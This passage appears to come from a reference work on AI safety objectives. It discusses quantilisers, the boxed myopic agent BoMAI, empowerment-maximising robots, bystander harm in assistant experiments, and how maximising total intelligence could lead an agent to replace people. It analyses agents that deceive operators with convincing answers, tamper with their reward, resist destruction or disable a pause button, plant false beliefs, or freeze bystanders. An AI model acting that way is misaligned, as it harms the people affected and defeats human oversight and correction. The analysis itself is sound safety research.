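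The bound is attractive because it holds even if nobody knows which plan is harmful. It also holds when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, although the top 1% may then be no better than the rest. But it applies to each decision separately, so an agent that made 10,000 such choices could have a 63% chance of choosing the hospital plan at least once.

The bound also doesn't protect against common misconduct. If 2% of the engineers' plans quietly used people's private records, all the plans in the top 1% might do so. A larger q would reduce this risk, but also how much the agent could improve on ordinary plans. The designers have to choose both q and whose behaviour to start from. The starting behaviour has more effect on other beings, because a quantiliser treats them roughly as the people it starts from would, with some behaviour made up to 1/q times as common. These consequences for an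 intelligence score are inferences from the bound.

### Removing the reason to seek power

Another kind of limit restricts which consequences matter to the agent. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards. BoMAI works in episodes and tries to maximise only the reward in the current one.

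Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining rewards are zero. BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when the rewards it optimises are already settled. Gaining control of a power station would therefore come too late to increase them.

Like Mentee, BoMAI leaves exploration to a mentor, but it hands over whole episodes at a time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI also eventually performs at least as well as its mentor.

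The sealed room only works if BoMAI also believes that outside events can't affect its reward. It might instead treat whatever number is in the computer's memory as its true reward, and trick the operator into starting something that later changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, past experience can't rule out this interpretation of its reward.

The proposed remedy is to make BoMAI favour hypotheses that need little memory to simulate an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a hypothesis's initial weight by β, a number below 1. If simulating the outside world takes 20 extra cells, a β of ½ reduces the weight about a million times, and a β of 0.1 reduces it 10^20 times. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually plan only with hypotheses under which seeking outside power is useless. The proof depends on several assumptions:

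- BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. This requires an enormous set of hypotheses, which makes the agent impossible to run in practice.
- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that lets outside consequences affect the reward uses more memory than the true one.
- Nobody tampers with the computer that runs the algorithm.

To support the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard and found that those for larger environments used more memory. They describe this as a proof of concept, and it is far from establishing that the assumption holds for a simulation of the world.

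The theorem also applies only in the limit and doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, offers only informal arguments about the period before then. It notes that no other algorithm for general intelligence had a comparable proof.

If the assumptions hold, BoMAI eventually has no reason to take outsiders' resources, or to steer or remove them, but it has no reason to help them either. It also has an incentive to give the operator convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues judge that this kind of deception isn't dangerous, and conclude that people could keep adjusting the system until it worked. They add that trial and error would not work against an existential danger. But their judgement seems too optimistic for answers such as drug designs, where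 a convincing mistake could hurt people before anyone noticed. The operator also still has to decide what earns reward.

### Scoring an agent on what people can do

Limits like these don't give other people's abilities any weight in the agent's objective. An agent could instead try to increase people's empowerment, for instance by unlocking doors so that their choices determined more of what happened to them. It would not need to know what they wanted.

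Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani discussed this approach for a single person in 2017. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues developed a simpler version in 2022, in which an agent maximises the number of choices available to another agent. This is easier to calculate because it depends only on the states the other agent can reach, not on its actions.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, base their measure on the goals a person could achieve:

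power = log₂ Σ (chance of achieving each possible goal)².

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If the person instead chooses between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different outcomes, there are four possible goals, and the person can reach any one of them with a chance of ½. The squared chances add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more.

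The measure also accounts for human error. People choose badly when they have too many options, so a robot maximising the measure would limit how many it offers. For someone who picks the intended option about 20 times as often as any particular alternative, the best number of options is about 19.

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a score that is essentially

−(1/2^(W₁) + 1/2^(W₂) + …),

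where W₁ and W₂ are the people's power in bits (the full version also discourages large changes over time). If two people have 1 bit each, the score is −1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person's term alone becomes −1, so the total is worse than before however much the other gains. A plain sum of bits would accept the trade if the other person gained more than one bit.

In the only experiment, a robot shared a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This demonstrates the idea well, but a test with one person can't show how well the robot would balance several people's interests.

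The analysis of other situations is less reassuring. The robot would generally let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently end its help. If it valued its help enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more of their possible goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and call for independent testing. A robot could therefore increase people's power while steering their choices, and might not let them refuse its help.

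### When helping one person disempowers another

Someone must also decide whose power counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that help one user while a bystander is present. They generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

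| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any decrease, however small. Figures near 50% therefore don't show that bystanders lost out on average, since an assistant with no systematic effect might produce similar ones. The 96% figure is much stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistants trained to infer goals treated the bystander's movements as interference, which they could remove by freezing the bystander. The assistants trained to empower the user already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to freeze the bystander.

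Individual cases show how an assistant can harm a bystander without intending to. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on top of the goal. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because opening the corner didn't help the user.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant disempowered the bystander, the combined target increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the others, but the user earned significantly less reward. Including bystanders helps, but somebody has to decide how much weight each person gets, because the measure of empowerment doesn't determine it.

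### The replacement problem

The target could be the sum of all beings' intelligence. This fits the any-system reading, on which an agent tries to raise intelligence wherever it occurs. Unlike a target based on the agent's own score, it gives people's minds positive value, but it doesn't protect the people who have those minds. The argument is this reference's own inference.

Suppose a person adds 100 points to the total, and a faster artificial mind using the same energy adds 300. If there is enough energy for 10,000 minds, people would score 1 million in total and artificial minds would score 3 million. Each death lowers the total by 100 and each replacement raises it by 300, so the maximiser replaces the people. It also has a reason to use any useful materials in their bodies.

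Intelligence doesn't protect the artificial minds either, since the maximiser will replace them when it finds a design that scores 400. The maximiser might keep some people if they contributed something that faster minds couldn't, but only while that remained true. Similarly, being interesting protected people from a curious agent only while there was more to learn.

Using the average instead creates an incentive to remove low scorers. If three beings score 80, 100 and 300, their average is 160. Removing the lowest scorer raises it to 200, even if there is plenty of energy for everyone. A target based on the lowest score has the same fault, because the same removal raises the minimum from 80 to 100.

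A score that gives extra weight to the least powerful also needs a rule about who is on the list. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a total that, with one natural setting, equals

−log₂ (1/2^(W₁) + 1/2^(W₂) + …).

Two people with 1 bit each give a total of zero. Adding a third person with 1 bit lowers it to −0.58, and adding anyone with finite power lowers it. If the list includes only people alive at the time, the robot has a reason to prevent births and can gain from deaths. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by modelling a fixed set of people. If one of the original two dies but stays on the list with zero bits, the total falls from zero to −0.58, so the robot has a reason to keep them both alive. But a fixed list gives no weight to people born later. The 2025 paper acknowledges that questions about population ethics and who counts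 as human might arise in very large settings.

Designers could prohibit replacement directly by requiring the agent to leave every existing being alive and free to refuse enhancement. This rule would keep total intelligence below its maximum, so designers could justify it only by holding that each being matters apart from the intelligence it contributes.

### Whether an amended target is still about intelligence

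Heitzig and Potham's measure of power resembles universal intelligence (Υ). Υ measures how well an agent achieves reward across many environments, while power measures how many different goals a person can achieve in one environment. Both measure ability, so a target of human power might seem to be a target of intelligence that includes other people.

But power depends on a person's circumstances as well as on their mind. A brilliant prisoner has little power, and unlocking the cell would increase their power but not their intelligence. An agent that maximised people's intelligence could therefore keep the prisoner locked up with excellent teachers, whereas one that maximised people's power would have a reason to open the door.

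Heitzig and Potham call the settings of their measure normative parameters. These determine how much reliability matters, how strongly to protect the least powerful, and how much weight to give the future. Measuring intelligence better can't determine what they should be. If a designer removed the protection for the least powerful and just added up everyone's power, the agent could take away one person's last choice to give another person more power, even if it measured everyone's abilities perfectly.

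These targets are therefore better described as broader sets of values that include ability. Calling them intelligence targets would hide the choices that determine how the agent treats people.
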